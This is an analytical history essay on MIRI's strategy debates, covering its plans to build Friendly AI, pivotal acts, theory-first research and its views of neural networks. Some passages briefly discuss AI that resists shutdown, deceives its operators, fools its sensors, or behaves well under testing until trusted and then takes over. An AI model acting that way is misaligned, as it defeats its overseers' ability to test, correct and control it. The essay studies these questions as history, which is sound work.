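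Yudkowsky suggested that the answers to hard philosophical problems would fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. He also thought that philosophers who couldn't agree about free will worked so differently from him that their failures were little evidence about his chances. Dai replied that he was afraid Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Another commenter questioned whether the problems needed solving, since people might build machines that pursued whatever their owners would have wanted after longer thought, or that left the owners in control, without first settling ethics or decision theory.

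Dai's argument assumed that a small team would one day finish a design and switch it on. If MIRI had no such plan, Yudkowsky could have said so and ended the argument without losing anything. He instead defended his ability to do the philosophy. His failure to deny the plan is fairly good evidence that he had one.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky and two people with whom Karnofsky often discussed MIRI: Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI announced the transcript on 13 January 2014, in a post that Brent (2014) forwarded to a mailing list. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), includes a disclaimer in which Steinhardt says some of his remarks were attempts to understand Yudkowsky's views rather than statements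 of his own. The speakers therefore had some chance to correct the text before it was published.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about producing public goods, meaning research that anybody could use.

Yudkowsky accepted neither option as Karnofsky had put it. He had "never held out much hope" for approaching some random AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the AI's builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. Any project with a reasonable level of concern could build it, not only one "in MIRI's basement", but he set that level far above anything he saw in AI at the time. He said MIRI was gathering people more to do research than to influence someone else.

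Yudkowsky's doubts about public goods came partly from how he divided up the problem. He expected about 10% of the work to go into the rule by which an AI would determine what to value, and the other 90% into making the rest of the AI reliable enough for that rule to survive while the AI improved itself. Most of a published solution would therefore also help people who wanted to build an AI and did not care about the rule. He said he would find a public research field much more attractive if he could see a way for everyone to learn how to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

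Muehlhauser said that he spread his probability across more possible developments than Yudkowsky did. When Karnofsky objected that the problem was too big for one team, Muehlhauser said it was a common and quite reasonable objection to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. He thought their more substantial disagreement was about information security, and whether researchers could tackle most of the problem in public when somebody would use the results to build an unsafe system. He also expected to learn certain facts about strategy only "from trying to build the systems". This remark could describe a plan to build an AI or just research on how one would work.

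Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed a large, decentralised academic field, something like string theory. He also expected researchers to solve the philosophical problems more easily once they had better AI to experiment on. He responded to the worry about secrecy by saying that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often with a government taking control of it.

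Steinhardt argued that the choice was a matter of degree. The more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in an AI's development somebody could add it. Building safety in from the beginning required the least technical work but much more outreach, because the builders had to be convinced early. On this view, MIRI's results might be useful to projects it didn't run. Amodei mostly disputed how an AI would have to be built. He doubted that a system with, for example, a visual component nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous. He also pressed Yudkowsky on why academics could not make progress on the problem if MIRI could.

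Nobody from MIRI said at this meeting that MIRI would definitely build the AI, or that it wouldn't. In response to the point about nonprofits, Yudkowsky said that he didn't think in those terms and instead looked at the problem and tried to direct resources at it. He also imagined learning that the National Security Agency had been running a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's. He said this would show that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem, and he did not treat it as a threat to MIRI's rightful role.

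The best reading is that Yudkowsky expected a small and exceptionally careful project to build the first Friendly AI, and that MIRI or its researchers might well be that project if nobody better appeared. This fits the phrase "functional equivalent" in Muehlhauser's post four months earlier. Quoting only "just go do it", Yudkowsky's description of the mission, makes the plan look more definite than it was, while quoting only the remark about the basement makes it look as if MIRI had no such plan.

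### From a sovereign AI to a single task

These early arguments were about an extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed, roughly, an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. People in the field call an AI that runs the future on this basis a sovereign. MIRI later turned to a more limited machine, which Yudkowsky called a task-directed AGI. Its makers would use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that would prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. People could then take their time over the harder questions.

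The change is hard to date. In June 2015, Yudkowsky created a page on task-directed AGI on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls that staff discussed possible pivotal acts, such as melting all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, the response was that the act had to be much bigger. Another person remembers a deliberate switch from one goal to the other around 2016, but is not confident of the date.

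The October 2013 transcript contains earlier signs of the change. Yudkowsky said that extrapolated volition was already "kind of" off to the side because it was too difficult to attempt at the time. He also described an intermediate stage in which a team had weakened its AI's design and kept people involved because the team did not trust itself to get everything right on the first try. He said the team should use such an AI to get out of that situation, not to "optimize the galaxy". One open problem he proposed was to design an AI that would not try to stop people from shutting it down.

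These remarks resemble the idea of a pivotal act, which the Arbital page described twenty months later. But they take up only a few lines of a very long transcript, and they stand out to a reader who knows what came next. They are good evidence that Yudkowsky had thought of using a limited AI in this way by 2013, but poor evidence that doing so was already MIRI's goal.

The new goal changed the AI's purpose but did not settle who would build it. As a small organisation, MIRI might have found it easier to imagine building a limited AI than a sovereign one. It might equally have decided that a large company could build the limited AI with MIRI's advice.

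### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Dai reopened the debate in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He argued that the plan had been bad even by what people knew in 2013. A small team was unlikely to find every hidden flaw in its design, so it could never have been justified in launching the AI. Success would also have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world would not have trusted them with. He also thought MIRI's example had encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

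Steven Byrnes, who had not been around at the time, answered that Dai was combining two decisions, whether to try to build an AI and whether to tell the world how important advanced AI would be. MIRI could have done either without the other. Byrnes suspected that only the publicity had accelerated anyone else's work, since DeepMind's founders probably did not expect MIRI to succeed. If he is right, we cannot infer what MIRI planned to build from evidence that DeepMind's founders heard Yudkowsky speak.

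The thread soon turned to whether the plan had existed. Dai had originally written that MIRI planned "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". The LessWrong user habryka objected, saying he had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade and their plan had basically always seemed to be to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the thinking of people who would make important decisions about AI. Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI". He also added Muehlhauser's sentence about a functional equivalent, which Taylor had found for him, and remarked that establishing what had been "common knowledge" on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took hard-to-find evidence.

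Both habryka and Dai qualified their first positions. After rereading the old discussions, habryka was more convinced that people had seriously debated building an AI. He also thought it plausible that MIRI had been trying to build one during its years of confidential research, which he understood less well. Dai said he was mainly describing arguments from more than twelve years earlier. He believed that a plan to build a more limited AI had lasted well beyond that period, but he was "not highly motivated" to find out how long, because the answer did not affect his argument.

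In a 2026 comment on Richard Ngo's history of the field, Dai wrote that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded an attempt to do this. Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still had the plan in 2016.

Dai gave three reasons. MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, he could not remember or find any clear retraction until much later, and he recalled hearing from Taylor, sometime after 2016, that MIRI was looking for recruits for "a serious push towards AGI". Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving, or had mostly moved, from a sovereign AI to a task-directed one, but he did not think this affected his point much.

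Ngo also made an argument that didn't depend on the date. Even if MIRI had intended to build an AI, he said, its first step was to solve agent foundations, and nobody would have built anything dangerous if that step failed. Another commenter cited an interview in which Yudkowsky said he had done his crying in 2015, apparently because he had come to think that superintelligence would arrive before anyone had solved alignment. That is some evidence against a confident plan to build in 2016. But Yudkowsky said it years later, and he could have despaired of the plan and still continued with it for lack of a better one.

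An intention to build advanced AI would not be enough to support Dai's conclusion about the money. The larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016 would have paid for four to six more researchers, and in its published plan for that year MIRI assigned its staff to two theoretical agendas and nobody to building an AI. More money would therefore have funded more theoretical work first, whatever MIRI hoped to do afterwards.

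### The timeline that an AI wrote

During the 2025 thread, one participant used Perplexity, an AI search service, to produce a long history of MIRI's strategy, and thought the result "pretty good". The history is useful for finding possible evidence, since it collects and links to mission statements, strategy posts and forum comments from more than twenty years. Its wording for the 2013 mission also agrees with the tax forms that Timelines cites. But it is much less reliable as evidence of what MIRI planned, and a reader can find several of its mistakes using the thread alone.

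One commenter had linked to a video in which Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us". The commenter noted that the video first appeared online in 2011 and that its recording date was unknown. The AI's summary called these remarks Yudkowsky's "2011 statements". If he recorded the video in 2007, it would be weak evidence of his plans in 2011.

The AI also said that Dai recommended cloning and embryo selection as early as 2004, but the 2004 message that Dai quotes in his post mentions neither. It suggests studying human cognition and planning how to enhance intelligence once the technology existed. Dai says in the thread that he took the term "iterated embryo selection" from something Shulman said in 2009.

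The AI made a more serious error in summarizing the October 2013 conversation. In its summary, Yudkowsky rejects the idea of influencing a random AI project "in favor of gathering a community that 'just [goes and does] it'". But in Open Philanthropy's transcript, "just go do it" comes from an earlier answer, about the mission. Yudkowsky described the community as people who do research. Joining the two answers makes them sound like builders instead, which was the point people in the thread were disputing.

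The AI described the 2013 mission as a softening of the original aim to create a Friendly AI. That description omits the 2010 mission, about theory and particulars, which the AI had quoted a few paragraphs earlier. MIRI replaced the 2010 version in 2013 with one that was more explicit about building AI.

The AI's dates for the move to a task-directed AI are no firmer. Its first answer dates the first strong documentary evidence of the change to November 2017. A follow-up answer gives 9 June 2015, the date on the Arbital page, and calls this a "smoking gun". Yudkowsky had started a page on the subject by then, but he last updated it in March 2017, so the current text may not be what he wrote in 2015. Starting a page also doesn't show that MIRI had changed its goal. The AI then reported that a consensus formed inside MIRI in 2016, and connected this with the comment about a switch "around 2016".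 The commenter was unsure of the date, and the AI had been told to use the thread as its starting point, so its timeline is not a second, independent source for 2016.

### Grading Dai's three pieces of evidence

The 2013 statements are the best of the three because they are contemporaneous, come from both the director and the founder, and agree fairly well with one another. But they predate several changes at MIRI. It got a new director in 2015 and a second research agenda in 2016, and by Dai's own account it was changing its goal in the same period. It could also have changed its mind about who would build the AI.

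The lack of a retraction is much weaker evidence. It would be good evidence if MIRI would probably have announced that it had given up the plan. MIRI did announce some changes, such as its move to mathematics in 2013. But if Dai is right that by 2016 MIRI had mostly replaced its goal of a sovereign AI with a task-directed one, it made this large change well before it set out the new approach in a fundraising post at the end of 2017. It could have dropped the idea of building the AI itself without announcing that either. There was also less to retract than Dai's argument suggests, because the official plan was only ever to build an AI "as necessary".

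Of the three accounts, only Taylor's covers the right period, and she was in a position to know. But it comes from Dai's memory of a conversation years ago, and Dai had been arguing against the plan since 2004. He may have understood her to mean what he already believed. The year is also uncertain. MIRI began a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017 and recruited programmers for it. If Taylor was describing that work, her account might show that in 2017 MIRI planned to build advanced AI, but not that it had kept the plan since 2013.

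Taylor is Dai's best witness, but her own comments in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* are more cautious than both his claims and what he remembers her saying. She wrote that MIRI thought AGI was necessary for a pivotal act, but it was unclear how much influence MIRI thought it had as an organisation. When habryka pressed her, she said that MIRI was encouraging pivotal acts generally, and that how far it was trying to carry one out itself was ambiguous. This does not contradict Dai, since an organisation can recruit for a push towards AGI without having decided to build it alone.

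### The odds that the plan survived until 2016

Suppose a reader starts out assigning a 50% probability to each of two accounts. In account A, MIRI's leaders still intended in 2016 for MIRI, or a team it assembled, to build the first advanced AI if the theory allowed it. In account B, they did not.

If A is true, there is perhaps a 90% chance that we would find statements like those of 2013. If B is true, the chance might be 45%, since MIRI could have held the plan and dropped it, so the likelihood ratio is 2. For the missing retraction, 96% and 80% are reasonable guesses, a ratio of 1.2. For Taylor's account as Dai remembers it, 20% and 10% give a ratio of 2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 4.8, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 83%.

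That estimate includes only the evidence Dai chose. Habryka's recollection of a decade among MIRI's researchers is evidence for B. If the chance that he would describe their strategy as he did is 30% under A and 60% under B, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the probability of A falls to 71%.

Other readers could reasonably choose different numbers. The table shows the effect of using ratios less or more favourable to Dai throughout.

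| Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2013 statements | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| No retraction that Dai could find | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Taylor's account, as Dai remembers it | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Habryka's recollection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four multiplied | 0.66 | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| Probability of A, starting from 50% | 40% | 71% | 94% |
| Probability of A, starting from 25% | 18% | 44% | 84% |

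A range from 18% to 94% is wide, but it rules out treating the plan's survival as an established fact, as Dai did when remarking on Open Philanthropy's money. It also rules out dismissing the plan's survival as an invention, because even a sceptic who accepts the middle ratios ends up close to even odds.

Asking Taylor to write down what she meant could change the estimate much more than searching further for a retraction, unless somebody found one. If she confirmed that MIRI was recruiting people in 2016 to build an AGI, her evidence might warrant a ratio of 10 instead of 2, which would raise the middle estimate from 71% to 92%. If she said that Dai had misunderstood her, a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 38%.

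A plan written for MIRI's board or staff in 2016 that stated who was to build the AI would settle the question. If Dai remembers Taylor's account correctly, an email inviting someone to join the push towards AGI would be nearly as conclusive. Either document might still exist in somebody's files.

MIRI's 2016 tax form offers an easier check, which anyone can make because American charities' tax forms are public. Timelines gives the mission with the words "as necessary, implement" for 2013, 2014 and 2015, but has no entry for 2016. If MIRI removed those words in 2016, that would seriously weaken Dai's claim, because they were part of a compromise with Yudkowsky, who probably wouldn't have given them up by accident. If MIRI kept them, that would support the claim only slightly, because organisations often copy the previous year's form.

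## Why theory came first and what was expected of neural networks

MIRI's 2016 tax form might show whether it still intended to build an AI, but not why it had spent the previous three years on mathematics. People who argue about the reasons often treat why MIRI started with theory and what its researchers expected of neural networks as one question, but the two need separate evidence.

### The case for theory in 2014 and 2015

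*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives MIRI's early reasons for starting with theory most fully. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wanted more than a system that passed its tests. They also wanted an exact statement of the problem the system had to solve and an explanation of why that particular system would solve it. The explanation had to wait for a practical design for smarter-than-human AI, but theorists could start work on the problem statement at once.

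Soares and Fallenstein's main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly in principle, by treating the possible continuations of a game as a branching tree and working backwards from the end. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could design shortcuts they had reason to trust. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers studying general intelligence were still in Poe's position. They wrote that it was "crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes could kill people.

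MIRI's 2014 agenda also gave a more practical reason. Without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin the practical work of aligning one. The "no suitable systems" explanation that MIRI's defenders give therefore predates ChatGPT. Neither this reason nor the agenda's argument that engineers would need theory in any case depends on a low opinion of neural networks.

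Soares developed the argument in July 2015 in *MIRI's Approach*. He looked for problems that MIRI couldn't solve even in a much easier form, for example with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted it to make as much diamond as possible. A program with that much power could try every model of the world up to some size and keep the ones that predicted its observations. But each model would be opaque code. The program could use a model to predict its next observation, but it couldn't find the carbon atoms in the model, so it couldn't work out which plan would produce the most diamond. Soares concluded that researchers were missing an idea as well as computing power.

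He used an analogy with probability theory to explain what he hoped the missing ideas would do. Neural network researchers, he wrote, could probably have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability. But they would have lacked tools for putting bounds on a system's errors, or for noticing that a system can never learn that a possibility is true once it has given it a probability of zero. Probability theory helps people build systems that are very different from a perfect probabilistic reasoner, even though nobody builds the perfect one.

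By this analogy, if neural networks could have got far without probability theory, they might also reach advanced AI without MIRI's theory. Soares argued that such an AI would be dangerous, not that nobody could build it. The analogy doesn't show that MIRI was working on the right theory or would finish it in time. Soares himself counted 46 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion.

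In the same essay, Soares remarked that testing is essential but not sufficient. He was discussing how confident people should be before they run a superintelligent system, and he wanted theory "in addition to empirical test data", so he wasn't rejecting experiments. His criteria for choosing problems better explain why MIRI left the experiments to others than this remark does. He wanted problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve.

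### Whether the theory was meant for every kind of AI

Duncan Sabien later said that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux". This is easier to believe because MIRI already thought by July 2015 that its theory would help with either. Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach* that solutions to MIRI's problems would help people design safer AI "regardless of their architecture", and he called this the controversial part of his case. He published it more than seven years before ChatGPT, so it can't be an excuse made up after ChatGPT's release.

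The 2014 agenda is less explicit. It expected the work to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred, but that claim doesn't address how the systems would be designed. The agenda was later revised as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which refers to problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. The revision also softens the case for theory. It says that only "certain theoretical insights" have to come first, and that without working designs it is hard to begin "most of" the practical work, instead of all of it.

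Both versions have the same report number, 2014–8, and MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) calls the retitled one "our 2014 technical agenda". Anyone who quotes "the 2014 agenda" should check which version they have, because the original makes MIRI look more committed to theory, while the revision makes its theory look more widely applicable.

None of these texts promises that the theory would make every kind of AI safe. Soares expected any highly reliable system to need at least some components designed for safety and transparency from the start. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that it did not expect most approaches to AGI to be "alignable after the fact" without delays of several years. It hoped to steer developers towards approaches that were easier to understand.

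That limits Sabien's defence. MIRI's argument for doing theory didn't depend on neural networks failing, but the theory would be much less useful if the networks succeeded quickly and their builders couldn't explain how they worked.

### What MIRI's researchers expected

Yudkowsky objected to neural networks on safety grounds well before the deep learning boom. In his 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he argued that they were opaque and hard to make more transparent, and that the people who developed them had not been thinking about Friendly AI. The chapter also contains an early version of the tank example that MIRI used in its 2016 agenda. We can't infer from these objections how likely he thought neural networks were to produce AGI.

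In replies to readers of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the forum post about the 2014 document, Soares wrote that he thought AGI would take more than a bigger database of common sense, a bigger version of OpenCog or "deeper neural networks". He also doubted that the practical systems of the day were close enough to AGI for safety work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later.

But he agreed that people could probably reach general intelligence with such methods, by adding more parts to systems they did not understand, much as evolution had. He expected there to be a shorter and safer route, just as engineers had found a way to fly without feathers. He worried that anyone who took the other route would be much more likely to end up with an unfriendly AI.

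In July 2015, in the comments under *MIRI's Approach*, Soares described what he thought the successful route would look like. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to set up a system, run it on lots of data, and then walk him through how it discovered general relativity. He asked whether his critic instead expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". So Soares expected AGI to learn from data, as neural networks do, but also expected its makers to be able to follow what it learned.

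That reply would have described the network behind ChatGPT fairly well. Soares thought of this possibility seven years before ChatGPT, but he did not expect it.

### Critics who objected at the time

The critic, Jacob Cannell, thought MIRI was applying an old style of computer science to a problem that approximation and experiment would solve. He pointed out that neural networks were replacing hand-written expert systems in one field after another. He argued that if the brain was an efficient design, AGI would probably be an artificial brain. He wanted researchers to test safety long before any system was superintelligent, for example on a population of a hundred childlike AGIs, and to keep the safest designs as the population grew.

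Cannell is now the obvious person to quote against MIRI, but he and Soares were both too optimistic about transparency. In answer to Soares's question, Cannell predicted that the programmer would use brain-like neural networks and would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". When ChatGPT came out, nobody had such knowledge of the network behind it. Cannell also conceded that "we can't really experiment with AGI just yet" and that there might be little time for experiments later, so theory would be useful if it could lead the way.

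Kaj Sotala, another commenter, made a narrower objection. He wrote that assuming unlimited computing power could send researchers looking in the wrong place, even though it might not make a problem harder. Soares worried about what would happen to an AI's goal of making diamond when the AI learned that atoms were not the most basic things in the world. Sotala replied that a real system would switch between rough and detailed models of the world to save computing time, and would never have a single true one. The question would then be how to keep its concept of carbon the same in all of them. He thought experimental machine learning was the best way to study this problem, and that AI researchers would have to solve it anyway.

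Other critics wanted experiments on systems that turned out not to matter. In the discussion of the 2014 agenda, Mark Friedenbach argued that general intelligence was a collection of learned heuristics and that MIRI's search for a clean theory resembled the search for El Dorado. He asked why MIRI didn't engage with the people who were already building such systems. He listed designs including CogPrime, the plan behind OpenCog, and older projects such as SOAR and ACT-R, but no deep neural network. If MIRI had taken his advice, it would have done more practical work and might still have missed deep learning.

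### The 2016 machine learning agenda

Jessica Taylor began to think around March 2016 that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning, at about the time some of her colleagues came to expect AGI sooner. The new agenda followed in May. At MIRI's question session that October, she explained that the agenda was based on the question of what research to do if the technology for AGI were known to be about twenty years away and to resemble deep learning. She also agreed with Open Philanthropy that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. This is one of the few numbers anyone at MIRI gave, but it covers AI of any kind, so it doesn't show how likely she thought the deep learning scenario was.

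A commenter explaining the agenda under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* that year called it a response to a "relatively pessimistic scenario" in which there was little time before AGI and the technology was not much more principled than deep learning. So by 2016, people who knew the agenda well took the possibility of AGI from deep learning seriously and regarded it as bad news.

Several of the agenda's eight problems now look well chosen. One was how to train a system to produce a report along with its work, so that a person could judge the work. If the system wrote a story, for instance, its trainer would want to know whether it had plagiarised the story, which could be hard to tell from the text. Another was how to train a system to imitate people at tasks such as answering questions. A third was how to give a system a goal in the world, such as putting a strawberry in a room, when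 it could fool its sensors instead. MIRI presented these as questions about what would follow if methods like those of 2016 led to AGI, not as predictions of language models.

In July 2016 MIRI said that about half of its time would go to the new agenda, but that did not happen. By June 2017 Taylor had stopped working on the agenda's problems, and Bensinger linked to her explanation in that month's newsletter. She wrote that progress had been slow, mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had been the agenda's official leader but had mostly done other things, including work on logical induction, and she admitted that this had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

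Taylor explained that the researchers had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition of how anyone would solve them. Purely theoretical work did not suit these problems, because it was unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Taylor acknowledged that she leaned strongly towards theory. The agenda's failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether MIRI should have run experiments on neural networks, because its researchers had approached machine learning as theorists.

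MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that two of the agenda's three main researchers, Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left the institute. It said that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" because of these departures and four new arrivals.

The clearest numbers come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), in which Soares forecast the year's progress in five areas on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI counted most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance (limiting the damage from people's mistakes) and value specification (giving a system the right goals).

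| Research area | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI graded its own work, so the results are not independent. But it had little reason to exaggerate failure, and the two areas that contained most of the machine learning agenda were the only ones that fell short of the forecast in 2016. The 2017 forecasts cover only research that MIRI meant to make public, so they may understate what it planned to do privately.

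In the same update, MIRI wrote that its senior staff thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed, and that they gave more weight to scenarios in which it resembled current machine learning. MIRI thus became more confident that the agenda's subject mattered, though it no longer hoped for quick progress on the agenda. It remained involved in machine learning by hiring engineers to build and test related safety ideas and by working on a research project with DeepMind.

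By December MIRI said its recent research had focused heavily on decision theory. It now placed most of the machine learning agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of how to hand a task to another agent and trust the result. Robust delegation was one of four categories of agent foundations, so MIRI had absorbed the newer agenda into the older one. The new directions that Soares announced in November 2018 did not revive the machine learning agenda. MIRI's staff still returned to the agenda's problems occasionally, but mostly did not think them tractable enough to deserve a heavy focus.

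An outsider could see part of this from MIRI's publications. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* says that its author had thought the 2016 move towards machine learning was a mistake, and that in practice the move seemed to have changed MIRI's direction less than expected. Someone who reads only the 2016 announcements will therefore overestimate how much machine learning research MIRI did.

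### Dismissed, distrusted or not foreseen

Since 2022, critics have accused MIRI of dismissing neural networks, and its defenders have answered that MIRI thought them unsafe. Both sides usually accept that MIRI did not foresee how well neural networks would work. Dismissing a technology and thinking it unsafe are independent judgments, so each claim needs its own evidence.

"Dismissed" is too strong if it means that MIRI ruled neural networks out as a route to AGI. In 2016 MIRI assigned half its research team to the scenario in which they led there. Soares had already granted in the earlier discussion that people might reach AGI by adding parts they did not understand. One recent critic, who had worked on and off near machine learning since the 1990s, thought MIRI's papers resembled Cyc, a long attempt to give computers common sense by writing it down as logical rules. The critic accepted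 a correction when someone pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years. Soares had also named Cyc among the approaches that would not be enough.

The charge is fairer if it is about experiments. Soares considered practical safety work on existing systems, including neural networks and OpenCog, and judged that it was unlikely to matter. The 2016 agenda was also theoretical, so it did not overturn that judgment. This evidence dates from 2014 onwards, so it can't show whether anyone at MIRI considered such experiments when it chose mathematics in 2013.

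There is good evidence that MIRI thought neural networks unsafe. Yudkowsky complained of their opacity in 2008, and in 2015 Soares wrote that researchers were improving deep networks without theory to explain why they worked so well. The 2016 comment about a pessimistic scenario and the December 2017 post express the same worry. These statements were all made by 2017. If the evidence were recent memories, there would be reason for suspicion, because this is also the explanation that flatters MIRI most today.

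MIRI largely failed to foresee how far neural networks would go. The best evidence is its reaction to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. In 2017 MIRI wrote that contemporary techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" in getting there, and it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed. A surprise recorded at the time is useful evidence because people easily forget that they were surprised, as Fischhoff's students did. MIRI's 2024 comment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's admission, reported by Clara Collier, are further evidence.

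It is harder to say how badly MIRI misjudged neural networks. Nobody there seems to have published a probability that they would lead to AGI, and "more than deeper neural networks" is consistent with many probabilities. If the first AGI turns out to need some further idea, Soares could still say that he was right. But he pictured a programmer who could explain how the system modelled the world, and that picture was clearly wrong.

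Cannell came close to predicting this in his public comments, which shows that it could be foreseen but not that foreseeing it was easy. Readers remember his comments because he was right about neural networks, and they rarely search old threads for people who were equally sure of OpenCog.

Another comment in the thread under *MIRI's Approach* shows how later readers can misjudge an old remark. In 2015, a commenter wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was "right around the corner". The commenter, who did not work for MIRI and had just been praising the theory behind deep learning, was discussing whether a professor trying to improve a classifier might suddenly destroy the world. There was no danger of that in 2015, but a reader in 2025 still called the remark "deeply ironic".

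### Whether there was anything to experiment on

The claim that early researchers had no suitable systems to study has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that no system was general enough to show the behaviour they feared most, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. This was true throughout the 2000s and for some years afterwards, and even Cannell accepted that there was no AGI to experiment on. A reader of the 2014 agenda wrote that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a generally intelligent prototype would be, but replied that nobody had one and that it would be imprudent to wait.

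MIRI's own documents count against the stronger claim that no existing system could teach researchers anything useful about safety. Both the 2014 agenda and *MIRI's Approach* illustrate the danger of unexpected solutions with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002, in which a simple evolutionary program was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. The program was nowhere near general intelligence, yet Soares and Fallenstein thought the experiment held an important lesson about generally intelligent systems. Other researchers could have deliberately looked for more such cases.

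Better systems appeared soon after MIRI turned to mathematics. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. The same year, DeepMind published a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained networks to play such games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of the network's behavior they preferred. The 2017 work used newer methods than those of 2013, but someone could have attempted a cruder version of it before 2016.

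People also suggested experiments at the time. In a discussion from the mid-2010s, a critic told a researcher then doing work for MIRI that recommendation systems at Google and Facebook were probably showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The critic argued that even a simple recommender that respected its creators' values would be a large step forward. The researcher agreed that a small demonstration of value learning would be relevant, but thought that a method that worked on weak systems might fail for a superintelligence, which would have to make important decisions unlike any in its training data.

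David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had a related doubt about Cannell's plan to test AI as it grew. An AI that meant to take over might behave well until its makers trusted it, so good test results could be misleading. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but a much weaker one to using experiments to discover new problems. The radio circuit and the misclassified images both revealed new problems in systems that could not hide anything.

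In 2016 the agenda that Dario Amodei and Chris Olah led described several safety problems as "ready for experimentation today". MIRI's researchers knew this work well and had discussed their own agenda with both men. From then on, they must have known that there were experiments to run, and could only have thought, as Soares had argued since the 2014 agenda, that the results were unlikely to tell them much about AGI. On this point, MIRI's reasons for putting theory first did depend on where it expected neural networks to lead.

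## What early writings meant by the difficulty of specifying values

MIRI's staff also wrote a great deal about how hard it would be to tell an AI what people value. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about seven months earlier, was evidence against their claims. Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that he had misread MIRI's old texts. This dispute is the fullest public one about what those texts mean, and most of the evidence is online.

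### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse. An AI understands human values if it can work out what people would approve of. People have a usable specification of those values if they can give a computer any outcome and get back a rating that roughly matches an ordinary person's judgment. An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

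Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argued that MIRI's writers had considered a specification of those values both important and hard to get, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

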